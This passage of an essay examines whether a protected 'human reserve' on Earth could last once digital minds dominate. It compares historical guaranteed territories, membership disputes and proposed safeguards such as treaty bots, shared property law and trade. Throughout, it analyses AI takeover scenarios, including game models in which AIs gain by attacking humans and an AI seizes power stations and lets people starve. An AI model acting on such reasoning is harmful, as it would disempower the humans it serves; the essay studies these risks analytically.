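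Telescope observations could be similarly ambiguous. If astronomers found many planets with rich life but no sign of technology, the inhabitants might be hiding it, or life might rarely develop it. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch hope that exploration will distinguish between their two explanations within half a century. That seems optimistic if the keepers are as capable as Ball supposed.

Earth's long history without obvious interference is weak evidence that advanced civilizations are deliberately leaving it alone. Any species able to ask Fermi's question, "Where is everybody?", must have evolved on a planet that nobody took over first. Even if expanding civilizations had seized almost every living planet they reached, the few species that evolved undisturbed would have a history like ours.

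Ball and Fogg show that a much stronger civilization could have coherent reasons to leave a planet alone, even if its inhabitants had nothing to trade and no means of defence. No one knows whether any civilization has acted on those reasons. Some of them would be weaker for a human reserve, because its residents would already know about the digital minds outside and could not develop as an undisturbed culture.

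## Where does the comparison with history fail?

The historical cases suggest an argument against relying on a human reserve:

1. Stronger powers have usually let the territories they guaranteed to weaker groups erode.
2. A human reserve would resemble those territories in the ways that caused the erosion.
3. So a human reserve would probably erode too.

*Against most AI risk analogies* collects comparisons of AI to an engineered virus, a corporation and something summoned by a spell, among others. These comparisons suggest very different futures, so a resemblance to a historical case proves little unless it extends to whatever caused the outcome in that case.

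### Do guaranteed territories usually erode?

There is no complete list of territories that stronger powers have guaranteed, so the "usually" in the first premise is based on the cases people remember. When an arrangement works, people tend to stop calling the territory a reserve. Bechuanaland kept most of its land under British protection and is now Botswana, which few people would include in a history of reserves. Failures also produce more lawsuits and official inquiries for historians to study.

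The effect could be large. Suppose 60 of 100 guarantees held and 40 failed, but historians wrote about 90% of the failures and only 20% of the successes. Readers would know of 36 failures and 12 successes, and conclude that three quarters of guarantees fail.

Other omissions make history look better than it was. A count of broken guarantees leaves out peoples that settlers destroyed before anyone offered them a treaty, and these are some of the worst outcomes. Reserves on land that nobody else wanted also make the record look better, because their guarantees were never tested.

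The better counts cover whole categories, and their results differ widely. American tribes lost nearly all of their land, nature reserves have lost comparatively little to legal cuts, and nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 have disappeared. These counts measure such different things that averaging them would be meaningless.

The cases better support a narrower premise, that guarantees tend to fail when the stronger side comes to want the territory, or control over it, and can change the terms alone or coerce the people whose consent it needs. The Black Hills and Eritrea met both conditions. Åland has military value but has not met the second condition. The argument's second premise must then be that a human reserve would meet both.

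### Did farmers leave room for foragers?

In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that digital minds would multiply quickly in a competitive economy and that their cultures would soon dominate the world. But he finds it inexplicable that some people expect digital minds to exterminate biological humans. In the discussion that followed, he pointed out that industrial societies are not exterminating traditional farmers, and that farmers did not exterminate all hunter-gatherers.

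One reader replied that, until recently, farmers did wipe out foragers wherever they reached them. In this view, the surviving foragers mostly lived on land that was hard to reach or of little use for farming. Marlowe (2005) describes a similar worry among anthropologists that the foragers they have studied may be a biased sample who survived only because they lived in marginal habitats.

Attempts to test this have produced mixed results. *Living on edge* (2006) reports a study in which Claire Porter and Frank Marlowe compared habitats by net primary productivity, the amount plants grow in a year beyond what they use to stay alive. The land of 36 forager societies averaged 600 grams of carbon per square metre, compared with 737 for 150 other societies. The difference could have been due to chance, and it came mainly from foragers living where it was too cold to farm.

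Cunningham, Worthington and colleagues (2019), in *Do modern hunter-gatherers live in marginal habitats?*, repeated the comparison with better satellite data and again found no significant difference between foragers and farmers. But foragers lived at latitudes of almost 70 degrees, while farmers rarely lived much beyond 50. Medupe, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Why did foraging, horticulture and pastoralism persist after the Neolithic transition?*, used a larger sample of 1,188 societies and a looser definition of foraging. They found that foragers' land was significantly less productive, but they doubt that productivity is a good measure, because much of what grows in a rainforest is wood and leaves that people cannot eat.

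These studies cannot settle the dispute with Hanson because they include only societies that lasted long enough for someone to describe them. A forager people that lost a fertile valley 3,000 years ago is missing from the data. Productivity also doesn't measure how hard a place was to reach, which was half of the reader's explanation.

Medupe and colleagues also warn that land may not stay safe if its only protection is that the stronger side cannot use it. Many parts of Africa where people recently foraged or farmed small plots now have intensive agriculture. Engineers drilled boreholes for irrigation, governments sprayed against the tsetse flies that kill cattle, and farmers put up electric fences against elephants. Earth's weather, water and gravity might similarly deter machines only until they found easy ways to deal with them.

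Hanson's example is still a good reason to doubt that extermination is inevitable. It is less reassuring about territory, because some foragers survived but lost most of the land they had used. Medupe and colleagues say that no pure foragers remain, and that groups who keep part of that way of life depend heavily on their neighbours.

### How a human reserve would differ

The main differences do not all favour the same side.

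| Feature | Historical territories | Human reserve | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the stronger side | Developed independently | Humans create the first digital minds | Humans |
| Starting position | Often already losing land or power | Humans hold the land and the power | Humans |
| Use of the land | Settlers wanted the same land | Machines may prefer space | Humans |
| Disease | Newcomers' diseases killed many people | Digital minds carry none | Humans |
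| Checking promises | Nobody could inspect a ruler's intentions | Others may be able to inspect software | Humans, at first |
| Speed of change | Usually years or decades | Possibly much faster | Digital minds |
| Outside guarantor | Sometimes available | Perhaps none | Digital minds |
| Labour and votes | Sometimes useful to the stronger side | Perhaps neither | Digital minds |
| Moral claim to resources | Settlers already had land elsewhere, or could buy it | Possibly very strong | Digital minds |

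### Creating the stronger side

People will create the first digital minds and can try to shape their motives and laws, whereas nobody in Mexico had any say in what the conquistadors wanted. This weakens the comparison Henry Kissinger and his co-authors made in 2024, when they wrote that AI is arriving "on our proverbial shores" like the conquistadors (quoted in *The Silicon Conquistadors*, E-International Relations).

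Most modern societies condemn colonialism. A post on the forum LessWrong asks whether an AI that shared their ethics would be unlikely to disempower humanity, and whether those ethics are stable. The historical evidence is not very encouraging. Countries such as the United States and Australia mostly came to condemn the taking of Indigenous land after they had taken it, and they have returned little land that other people were using, so it is hard to know how well their principles would survive a large new temptation.

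Even if the first generation of digital minds turned out well, later generations might not share its values. Hanson expects competition to move digital cultures quickly away from human ones, and he welcomes this because he thinks present human culture is drifting into dysfunction. He also thinks keeping digital minds servile and their cultures fixed looks much like slavery, so on his view the control that would make a reserve safer could be a serious wrong.

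The effect of competition is easy to illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose that 99% of digital minds want to protect humans, and that the other 1% make 10% more copies in each generation because they spend nothing on protection. The two groups would be equal in size after

ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48 generations.

If each generation lasted a week, this would take less than a year. The majority could prevent it by regulating copying while they still had the power. Bostrom and Shulman favour such regulation in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) because unregulated evolution would override the values of existing governments and voters.

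Humans also start with all the territory and political power, so they could write the terms themselves. This puts them in a much better position than the California tribes whose treaties the Senate refused to ratify. But the advantage would last only until power shifted. India's princes governed their states when they negotiated their pensions, and the constitutional promise to pay them lasted less than 22 years.

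### Land and disease

Settlers and Indigenous peoples often competed for the same places because, as humans, both needed fresh water, fertile soil and a tolerable climate. Digital minds need energy, materials and somewhere to release heat. Asteroids can supply the materials without the need to lift them off a planet, and only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output reaches Earth.

This is probably the strongest reason to expect a human reserve to do better than the Great Sioux Reservation did, but it applies mainly after industry has moved into space.

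Digital minds might also want control over Earth without wanting its land. If residents could build a rival superintelligence, the guarantor might insist on inspecting their laboratories and then on approving their laws, so residents might lose their self-government while keeping all their land. India had a similar security interest in Kashmir, where autonomy shrank long before outsiders could buy land.

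Epidemics killed a large part of the Indigenous population of the Americas and left the survivors less able to resist. Digital minds would not spread smallpox or measles by meeting people, which removes one cause of past disasters. However, an AI or a human could still deliberately release an engineered disease, and waste heat from industry could harm people unintentionally.

### Promises that others can check

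The Sioux could not know in November 1875 that President Grant had secretly decided to stop protecting the Black Hills. It might be easier to check a digital guarantor's intentions. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that engineers could build "treaty bots", AI systems designed to enforce an agreement permanently. Each new enforcer could be an exact copy of the last, with the same commitment, whereas human officials retire and their successors may disagree with them.

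Bostrom and Shulman describe two ways for parties that distrust each other to accept such a system. They could build it together and make sure both understand it, but this fails if one side hides a flaw that the other cannot detect. Alternatively, the less skilled side could design it and the more skilled side could inspect it. This is safer for the less skilled side, but only if that side can design a system capable enough for the job, which for many treaties would mean at least human-level AI.

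Humans would eventually be the less skilled side, so both methods work best early, before the gap in ability becomes too wide. A system that is trustworthy when humans approve it would also have to resist later tampering. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker could replace a population of digital minds while leaving its hardware intact, and so capture everything it produces. A human reserve could lose its guarantor this way even if the guarantor was still committed to protecting it.

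Verification is still better than any safeguard the Sioux or the Koreans had. If the methods worked, they would solve much of the commitment problem, because the stronger side could make itself unable to break its promise.

### A century in five weeks

In the earlier illustration, seizing a territory at first cost 1,000 times what it would yield, and the promise lasted 99 years. The same formula gives a much shorter time if the territory's value to the stronger side doubles every year and the cost of seizure stays constant:

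t = ln(1,000) / ln 2 ≈ 10 years.

Suppose a promise to leave a territory alone lasts only while seizing it would cost more than the territory is worth, and that the cost starts at a thousand times the gain. If the territory's value doubles every year, the promise lasts about 10 years. A starting cost of a million times the gain would extend this to only about 20 years. With the original starting cost, the promise also lasts about 10 years if the territory's value stays constant while the cost of seizure halves every year. If the value doubles and the cost halves every year, it lasts about five years.

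Yearly doubling is assumed rather than forecast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as expecting a transition of roughly a decade to an economy dominated by AI, perhaps followed within a year or two by a move to even faster growth. He extrapolates from earlier changes in the growth rate of the world economy, and the article questions why that pattern should continue. Even if the digital economy did double every year, Earth's value to it might not, because an economy that grew by using more asteroids could come to depend less on any one planet. If Earth's value grew by 5% a year and the cost of seizing it stayed constant, the promise would last 138 years.

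Fast change would also make legal remedies less useful. Eddie Mabo's case took ten years to reach its final judgment, and the Sioux waited 43 years for permission to sue over the Black Hills. If seizing a territory became profitable within a decade, the seizure could be complete before a court working at human speed had ruled.

Political change might speed up along with the economy. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept happening as often as they have in history, but on digital timescales, a person would have to live through an implausible number of them. Suppose digital minds think 1,000 times faster than people and have one such upheaval in each of their centuries. At that speed, Åland's 104 years of autonomy would correspond to about five weeks, and a person who lived for 80 years would live through 800 upheavals. To have a 50% chance of surviving them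 all, a reserve would need a 99.91% chance of surviving each one.

This example probably exaggerates the danger, because factories and armies cannot speed up as much as thought. Faster minds might also settle disputes before they became violent. But if digital politics ran even ten times faster than human politics, a promise with a good record by human standards would not be nearly good enough.

### Who would need the residents?

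*Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares a superintelligent AI to the Normans, who conquered England in 1066 with a few thousand troops and then rebuilt its landholding, law and church around themselves. The English nobility lost most of its power, but most ordinary people stayed on the land, where the Normans needed them to grow food and pay rent. Digital minds with robots might have no comparable use for humans.

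South Africa's homelands helped employers use Black workers without giving them a permanent place in the cities. A power that needed no human workers would have no reason to copy that system, so people would be spared this kind of harm. But people who live on payments from a digital economy would also lack the power to strike, because they would have nothing to withhold.

Some historical territories had support from voters outside them. The chiefs of Bechuanaland won over British churchgoers, and Åland benefits from Finland's Swedish-speaking minority. Digital voters could vastly outnumber biological humans, but some might be uploads who remember living on Earth and have relatives there. Their support could matter a great deal in close elections, though it might weaken as copying changed the electorate.

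An outside guarantor is harder to imagine for Earth. Austria could withhold something Italy wanted, and a foreign coalition could drive Iraq out of Kuwait. If one digital power controlled everything beyond Earth, nobody would be strong enough to do either. If there were several, one of them might defend Earth to stop a rival from gaining it. But the rivals might also fight over it, since Fazal found that states caught between rivals were especially likely to disappear.

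### Moral claims against the reserve

Settlers often defended taking land by saying they would use it better. Digital minds might have a much stronger case for this claim. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. If digital minds could turn resources into well-being this efficiently, a simple utilitarian view would require giving them everything, even if humanity died out as a result.

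At the ratio in Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical example, the energy that sustains eight billion people could sustain 960 billion digital minds. The people would then resemble India's princes, a small group with an expensive inherited privilege, more than the Sioux, whose neighbours had other land. Digital voters could end the reserve out of a sincere concern for justice.

Most moral views do not go this far. Shulman and Bostrom note that many forbid taking one person's possessions to benefit another, and that people commonly accept stronger duties to their own communities. But Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether favouring humans over digital minds with equal moral status would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Community ties would not always justify favouring humans, because people may have closer ties to an AI they work with than to a stranger on another continent.

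The size of space makes a compromise easier to defend than in the historical cases, though it gives an indifferent AI no reason to spare Earth. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that each person should receive at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe. If the accessible universe contains a septillion star systems, each person would receive a billion of them. Earth is tiny by comparison, so digital minds with strong claims to most resources could still have only a weak case for taking Earth as well.

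### Who would play the settler?

The United States promised the Sioux their land, but miners were the first to invade it. Even if a digital government were as sincere as the officers who at first kept the miners out, a human reserve might still lose land to groups the government failed to control.

Bostrom and Shulman expect unclaimed resources in space to become much more important as robots and digital minds multiply. A society with access to them could soon grow far larger than one without, and once it was overwhelmingly strong, it could easily coerce the other. They think current borders and property rights do not provide a stable framework, because most of the Solar System's resources lie outside any national territory. A small group that left for the asteroids could return stronger than the power that had made the promise.

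Yudkowsky argues that if OpenAI stopped at an easygoing AI, Meta or one of a dozen start-ups would keep going. The same could happen among the AI systems they built. Some of the settlers might be humans, such as company owners who used machines to mine land that other people lived on.

Punishment might not deter digital settlers as well as it deters people. Brazil reduced illegal mining in Yanomami territory by sending police and soldiers. This works partly because miners do not want to go to prison or die. Bostrom and Shulman describe groups of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a common goal. Such minds would not fear individual punishment, so a government would have to threaten their goal or whoever created the group.

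Hanson and others object to treating AIs as a single side. Intelligent people do not unite to rob everyone else, and digital minds with different interests might not unite against humans. Such division would make a coordinated attack less likely, but it would also mean that no single promise could bind them all. A single digital power could control the settlers, but nobody could make it keep its promises. If there were several powers, one might protect Earth from another, but each would also have to control its own settlers.

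## Who could live in a human reserve, and what would be owed to those kept out?

A government that could keep settlers out of a human reserve would still have to decide who counted as human. Moravec proposed banishing from his human Earth anyone who went beyond human limits, but that rule is harder to apply to particular people than it sounds.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a stroke takes away a woman's speech and a brain implant restores it. Moravec would let her stay, since he counted hearing aids and artificial hearts as early forms of enhancement and allowed residents to become more intelligent. But if she upgrades the implant every few years, it may eventually do most of her thinking. His rule forbids "robotic conversion" without specifying how much of a brain a person can replace, and no single upgrade would feel like emigrating. If officials decided she had passed the limit, she would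 lose her home, her income and her vote. She would therefore have good reason to hide her upgrades, although Moravec meant his compromise to prevent secret conversions.

Moravec's severance payment would let an upload live freely in space, but his rule includes no way for her to return to Earth if she misses her family. Voters might have allowed a copy of her, edited to prefer staying, to remain on Earth. Her children would then have someone very like their mother, but the upload in space would still be separated from them. Moravec also expected robot physicians to rebuild living people from digital recordings, so she could perhaps return in a biological body. He did not say whether this would restore her legal standing.

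Calling home would be difficult too. From the asteroid belt, a message and its reply take half an hour to an hour. If she thought a thousand times faster than her family, the wait would feel like three to six weeks. From lunar orbit, the exchange would take less than three seconds, so she would care a great deal about how far the reserve's boundary extended into space.

Moravec set no minimum age for renouncing legal standing, but few societies would let a 14-year-old girl who wanted to leave make such an irreversible choice. Waiting could be dangerous, though, because he expected minds in space to develop faster than anything on Earth and to absorb those that fell behind. He thought this might routinely happen to people who stayed on Earth too long before converting. He made no provision for someone who wanted to settle in space and keep her human body and her vote.

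The last case is an AI system that has run a hospital on Earth since before the reserve existed. Moravec would let it stay, subject to corporate law and with no vote. If engineers built it to enjoy the work, it may want nothing more. If it wants independence, the rule gives it nothing, because the severance payment compensates people for giving up a legal standing that the AI never had. A stricter reserve, such as one of Tegmark's human-only zones, would remove it.

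### Membership by ancestry

American tribes have long decided who belongs to a small community inside a much larger one. Lussenden writes in the *California Law Review* that most require a minimum "blood quantum" (the fraction of a person's ancestry that comes from the tribe), often one quarter. The US government introduced these requirements to strip Native people of land and other rights. Tribes now often use them to ensure that citizens have real ties to the community, but people below the minimum cannot join however close their ties are.

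A child's fraction of tribal ancestry is the average of its parents' fractions. If a member with full tribal ancestry has children with an outsider, and each later generation also has children with outsiders, the children have a fraction of one half, the grandchildren one quarter and the great-grandchildren one eighth. Under a one-quarter rule, the grandchildren are the last generation to qualify for membership. Lowering the requirement to one eighth would add only one generation.

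*Red Lake Nation Population Projections* (MartinRogers, Liebler and Garcia, 2024) examines how this affects a Chippewa nation in Minnesota. Of its 16,326 enrolled citizens in 2022, 24% were recorded as having exactly one quarter Red Lake ancestry. Their children can enrol only if the other parent also has at least one quarter. Many of these children will not qualify, because about four in five married Native men aged 15 to 44 in Minnesota have a non-Native wife.

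The Star Tribune's *Red Lake Nation foresees steep population decline* (2022) reported that the nation expected to shrink to about 1,000 citizens within a century under its current rule. That projection came from an earlier version of the study, which overestimated births by wrongly assuming that every man aged 15 to 44 had a partner. Correcting the mistake should make the projected decline steeper. Red Lake's tribal secretary, Samuel Strong, said in a news release published by ICT that every one-quarter rule the study considered would reduce the population to nearly zero, even if ancestry from other tribes counted. He thought a one-eighth rule might keep the population near its present size.

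Tribes can also change the records. In 2019 Red Lake declared everyone on its 1958 membership roll to have full Red Lake ancestry. If a man had been listed as one half, and he and his children all had children with outsiders, his grandchildren's recorded ancestry rose from one eighth to one quarter, enough to enrol. The Crow Tribe is considering a similar change for all its current members. Without it, projections suggest enrolment could fall by more than half in two generations, according to Buffalo's Fire's *Crow Tribe considers enrollment reset*. The Umatilla tribes of Oregon may vote in November 2027 on lowering their ancestry requirement, according to the Confederated Umatilla Journal's *CTUIR considers lowering enrollment blood quantum*.

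A shrinking membership can endanger the land as well. In a VOA report, the scholar Jill Doerfler worries that if a tribe had no citizens left, the government could end its obligations and take the territory. A human reserve could face the same danger if it required unmodified ancestry. Implants are not hereditary, but some genetic changes are, so if a resident had children with a more heavily modified partner, the children might not qualify. Residents could relax the rule before membership ran out only if they controlled it. Even then, a guarantor that had promised to protect a particular kind of human might refuse to recognize members admitted under the relaxed rule.

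### The Martinez children

Julia Martinez, a member of Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, married a Navajo man in 1941. Two years earlier, the Pueblo's council had adopted a rule that admitted the children of men who married outsiders but excluded the children of women who did. Her children grew up on the reservation. A trial court found that such children spoke Tewa, the Pueblo's language, and were culturally Santa Claran "for all practical purposes". But they could not vote in tribal elections or inherit their mother's home, and they would have no right to stay after her death. Her husband could not solve the problem by becoming a member, because the Pueblo did not naturalize anyone.

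The trial judge upheld the rule. He reasoned that a community defines itself through its membership rules, and that outsiders who overrode them would destroy its culture while claiming to save it. An appeals court disagreed because the rule was recent, discriminated by sex, and did not rationally identify who was culturally Santa Claran.

In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the Pueblo without deciding whether its membership rule was fair. The Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968 requires tribes to give people the equal protection of tribal law, but the Court held that federal judges could enforce the Act only for people in detention. Others would have to use the tribe's own institutions. At Santa Clara, the council that had made the rule also held judicial power, and Martinez had already tried to persuade the tribe to change the rule.

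The upload who wants to rejoin her family would be in much the same position if she could appeal only to the reserve's voters. An outside court could hear her case, but that would take some control of membership away from the residents. A reserve could avoid part of this conflict by separating residence from political membership. Between 150 and 200 non-members already lived at Santa Clara beside about 1,200 members. A secure right to stay and to inherit the family home would have given the Martinez children much of what they lacked, even without a vote.

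### Raising children to stay

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned children who might later want to leave their community. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three Amish parents kept their children, aged 14 and 15, at home after eighth grade. They believed high school would draw the children away from a faith that required a life apart from the modern world. A local court fined each parent $5.

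The Supreme Court sided with the parents. An expert had testified that Amish training in farm and household work was ideal preparation for adult life in the Amish community. The state objected that children who left would be poorly prepared for life outside. The Court called this "highly speculative", said there was no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members, and expected that hard-working farmers could find jobs elsewhere.

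Justice Byron White, who joined the majority, noted testimony that many children left the faith when they grew up, and said some might want to be physicists or ballet dancers. He still supported the parents because the children had completed eight years of school and might be able to catch up later. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that the Court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's without asking the children what they wanted. Only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified, and Douglas wanted the courts to hear the other two.

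Douglas cited a Pennsylvania church that had lost 30% of its members, and reports of losses as high as 50% elsewhere. To keep its population steady, a community that loses 30% of its children needs nearly three per couple, and one that loses half needs four. A human reserve with a low birth rate would therefore be tempted to discourage young people from leaving.

The Court's confidence about the Amish would be misplaced in a human reserve. A young person who left an Amish farm could find work in the next town, but someone who left Moravec's Earth by converting would give up her body and her legal standing, and might never be able to return. Basic schooling would prepare her poorly for that decision. The reserve would owe its children an honest education about life outside, contact with people who had left, and a chance to be heard separately from their parents.

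### Would exclusion be discrimination?

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing arrangements between humans and digital minds against two principles that Bostrom and Yudkowsky published in 2014. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of. The principle of ontogeny non-discrimination applies the same rule to two such beings that differ only in how they came into existence.

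The substrate principle would give equal moral status to an upload whose mind worked just as it had in her body, and the ontogeny principle would extend it to a similar mind that engineers had designed from scratch. But equal moral status does not by itself give anyone the right to live in a particular place. A Finn from Helsinki has the same moral status as an Ålander, yet must acquire the right of domicile before voting for Åland's parliament. The Finn can qualify after five years, whereas an upload might never qualify to live in a human reserve.

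Many digital minds would also fall outside the principles because they can do things humans cannot, such as copying themselves thousands of times. Shulman and Bostrom propose asking what rules people would accept if humans had the same ability. If anyone could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would probably limit births or make parents pay a deposit towards each child's support. If people could duplicate themselves, all the copies might have to share one vote.

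A reserve could offer the upload similar terms: one running copy, at human speed, with one vote. If she accepted and the reserve still refused her, it would be excluding her because of what she was made of. Moravec's ban on major growth fits the two principles fairly easily, since it limits what residents can do, but his ban on robotic conversion is much harder to defend when the converted person has only ordinary human abilities.

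The best reply is that an upload could hide an extra copy more easily than parents could hide a child, and a single hidden copy could multiply. This is a good reason to be cautious about admitting large numbers of strangers, but a weaker reason to refuse a few returning relatives, since inspectors could check their hardware.

Engineers might avoid the dispute by building digital minds that do not want to live on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom give two reasons why this could be less objectionable than engineering a child's wishes. Programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default, and they might be able to do so without leaving the mind with suppressed desires that conflict with those preferences. Neither reason would justify editing an upload who already wants to return to Earth.

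### The case for keeping others out

The strongest argument for a reserve is that biological humans, unlike machines, cannot easily live anywhere else. This justifies putting human needs first when they conflict with those of digital minds, for example over sunlight or waste heat. But the argument gives little reason to remove a hospital's AI if its computers fit in one room and it does not make copies of itself.

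Humans were also on Earth first. Prior possession is a common basis for property, and it supports their claim to the planet against digital minds arriving from space. But the hospital's AI was created on Earth, before many living humans were born. To exclude it on this ground, humans would have to claim the planet as a species rather than as individuals.

Communities may also have a right to control a territory to preserve their way of life, but a community can include the digital minds that work in it. Like the Martinez children, the hospital's AI might belong to the place in every way except the one the rule requires.

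Some bargaining theories would entitle humans to a large share only because they were powerful when the parties made the agreement. That is a poor basis for a permanent reserve, because the same reasoning would entitle digital minds to take more as they grew stronger.

### The homelands test in both directions

The test drawn from South Africa's homelands is what happens to a person who never enters the territory. For a human reserve, that person might be a woman born in a settlement on Mars. A digital government could tell her that humans already have Earth and therefore have no right to vote or own land anywhere else. Under that arrangement, humans would give up rights to nearly everything in the Solar System in return for a planet they already had.

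The reserve would pass the test if people elsewhere kept their rights and Earth's residents kept any property they owned in space. Humans could still exchange some of those claims for stronger protection on Earth, as the Inuit did in Nunavut, but they would have to be free to refuse.

The test applies in reverse to the hospital's AI, which has never left Earth. Suppose it had gained the right to live there, and a new law then made it a citizen of outer space and ordered it to leave. Like Stephen Tshwete in South Africa, it would have become a foreigner without moving, and offering it half the asteroid belt would not fix that. The reserve would pass the test if digital minds already living on Earth could stay with their existing rights, or leave in exchange for compensation they freely accepted.

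A government could evade this half of the test by never giving digital minds any rights that it could later cancel. The non-discrimination principles are needed because they apply even to digital minds the law has never recognized.

Letting existing digital residents stay also raises the problem of copies. If a resident AI could make a million copies of itself and each had a right to live on Earth, they would overwhelm the reserve. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. Limiting each AI to one running copy would avoid that question, and people might accept a similar limit if they could duplicate themselves. But barring an AI from having even one successor at the end of its life would go further, and would resemble Mulder's 1978 bill, which let Transkeians keep their right to live in South African cities but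 denied it to children born after independence.

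## What terms would make a human reserve more likely to last?

Fair rules about who may live in a human reserve would do little good if the guarantor later abandoned the reserve. The proposed safeguards aim either to shape what the stronger side wants or to increase what it would lose by breaking its word. Nearly all of them require humans to act while they still have more power.

### Minds built to keep the promise

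The large majority of sympathetic digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom describe would protect the reserve through ordinary politics. If 90% of voters wanted to keep the reserve, a proposal to abolish it would fail however few humans there were. Such proposals would keep failing if those voters designed their successors to agree with them. Finland's Swedish-speaking minority gives Åland a weaker version of this protection.

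Shulman and Bostrom are uneasy about engineering consent at all, and they also worry that a built-in wish could harm whoever has it. A person engineered to please her parents might feel terribly guilty about disappointing them and sacrifice too much of her own life. Shulman and Bostrom hope that a milder concern for humans would avoid this.

Consent that engineers can produce at will is also poor evidence that the terms are fair, because the same engineers could build minds that gladly accepted slavery. Shulman and Bostrom mostly avoid this problem by defending their compromise as a hedge between moral views and a way to prevent conflict. Minds built to support the bargain would keep it going, but a mind built without that support should also be able to reasonably accept the terms. Such a mind could more easily accept giving humans a small share of resources than a ban on all digital minds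 on Earth.

This safeguard would also be the hardest to repair. If a mistake in training left digital minds devoted to some altered idea of humanity, the residents might not find out until those minds were in charge.

### One property law for everyone

Robin Hanson would rather rely on law than on good motives. In a 2009 post quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so the locals' respect for property matters most. Robots would need law to keep the peace among themselves. If the same law covered humans, taking human property would make every robot's property a little less secure, and humans could live for a long time on their "retirement income".

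Hanson's argument that seizing one group's property hurts other owners is attractive because it does not require robots to like anyone. But majorities have often taken one group's property while keeping their own safe. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) quotes the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism and used the money to find more of them. Foreigners grew reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchant, because they could not collect a debt from a partner in prison. The seizures hurt other property owners, as Hanson's argument predicts, but they continued because the Inquisition kept the proceeds while others bore most of the losses.

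India's princes lost their privy purses but kept the private property they held under the same law as other Indians. This suggests that Hanson's argument works best for ordinary property. A territory closed to digital minds is a special privilege, and digital owners could abolish it without weakening their own property rights.

Equal treatment could even end a reserve lawfully. Many governments can buy land compulsorily at a fair price, and the Black Hills ruling left Congress free to take treaty land if it paid. Taxes could have the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every landowner pays 1% of the land's value each year, and that the residents' income starts at ten times their tax bill. If the land's value to machines grows 5% a year faster than that income, the tax will consume all of it after

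ln 10 / 0.05 ≈ 46 years.

Humans would do well to hold their investments under the common law of property, but the territory would need separate protection.

### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. They focus on AIs of roughly human ability whose goals differ from people's. Under current law, such an AI would belong to a company that could switch it off or reprogram it, so it would have little to lose by fighting back.

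In one model, humans and AIs each choose whether to attack. If neither attacks, each side receives a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it receives 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each receives 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

A contract not to attack would not help, because the winner of a war would leave no court able to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead want AIs and humans to make many small deals that courts can enforce, such as a vaccine design in return for computing time. If each deal is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 deals would give each side more than the 5,000 units it could have won by a surprise attack.

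The calculation treats a distant gain as equal to an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally mean only that more deals were needed, but that holds only if the parties are patient. If each deal is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth

3 / (1 − δ),

which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. For parties who value gains 5% less for each year of delay, this means at least 86 deals a year. A busy economy would manage that easily, but an AI in a great hurry might never find trade the better choice.

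Trade also has to continue without a known end. If both sides knew which deal would be the last, each would gain more by attacking than by trading, and expecting that attack would give each side a reason to strike earlier. Even when peace is worth far more than war, each side is better off attacking if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs legal rights would help by signaling that humans intend to cooperate.

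Evidence from human affairs supports the general idea that economic ties encourage peace. In one review, studies linking trade to peace outnumbered those finding the opposite by about two to one. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But a future in which one partner has almost nothing to sell is more like the situation in Hong Kong, where Beijing's restraint weakened as China came to need the city less.

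Salib and Goldstein accept that their plan fails once AIs gain nothing from humans. They expect this to happen later than many people think, because it depends on which resource AIs are short of. If chips are scarce, an AI could gain by hiring people to maintain its servers and paying them in energy or medicine, since people don't need chips to work. If energy is scarce, feeding human workers uses up the scarce resource, so the AI would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve.

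A powerful AI might end an energy shortage by developing fusion, they suggest, though continued growth would eventually bring the shortage back.

A human reserve is in a worse position than the mixed economy Salib and Goldstein describe, because it keeps digital minds out and so loses some of the trade that is supposed to protect it. It also burdens the stronger side and gives it nothing in return. Salib and Goldstein reject a bare right for AIs not to be shut down for the same reason. The right would burden humans, so AIs would doubt that humans would keep honouring it.

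Their figures show how fragile such a gift can be. When a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000, humans can secure peace by giving the AIs 1,500 and keeping 3,500. When it is worth 3,999, no division works, because the AIs need more than 1,000 to stay peaceful and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. Digital minds would have similar reasons to tire of a reserve. The residents could give them a reason to keep it by exporting goods, services or knowledge, as long as the residents did not have to sell land.

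### Several powers and their police

Moravec added anti-trust rules to his police clauses. They would limit collusion between robot companies and force any company that grew too large to split into competitors. An outlaw company would then always face a stronger group of law-abiding ones, and humans could pay some companies to use force against others. Kuwait similarly recovered its independence when a stronger coalition drove out Iraq.

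A balance of power needs constant correction. Suppose that ten equally strong digital powers guarantee a reserve, and that one of them grows 10% a year faster than the rest. It will be as strong as the other nine combined after

ln 9 / ln 1.1 ≈ 23 years.

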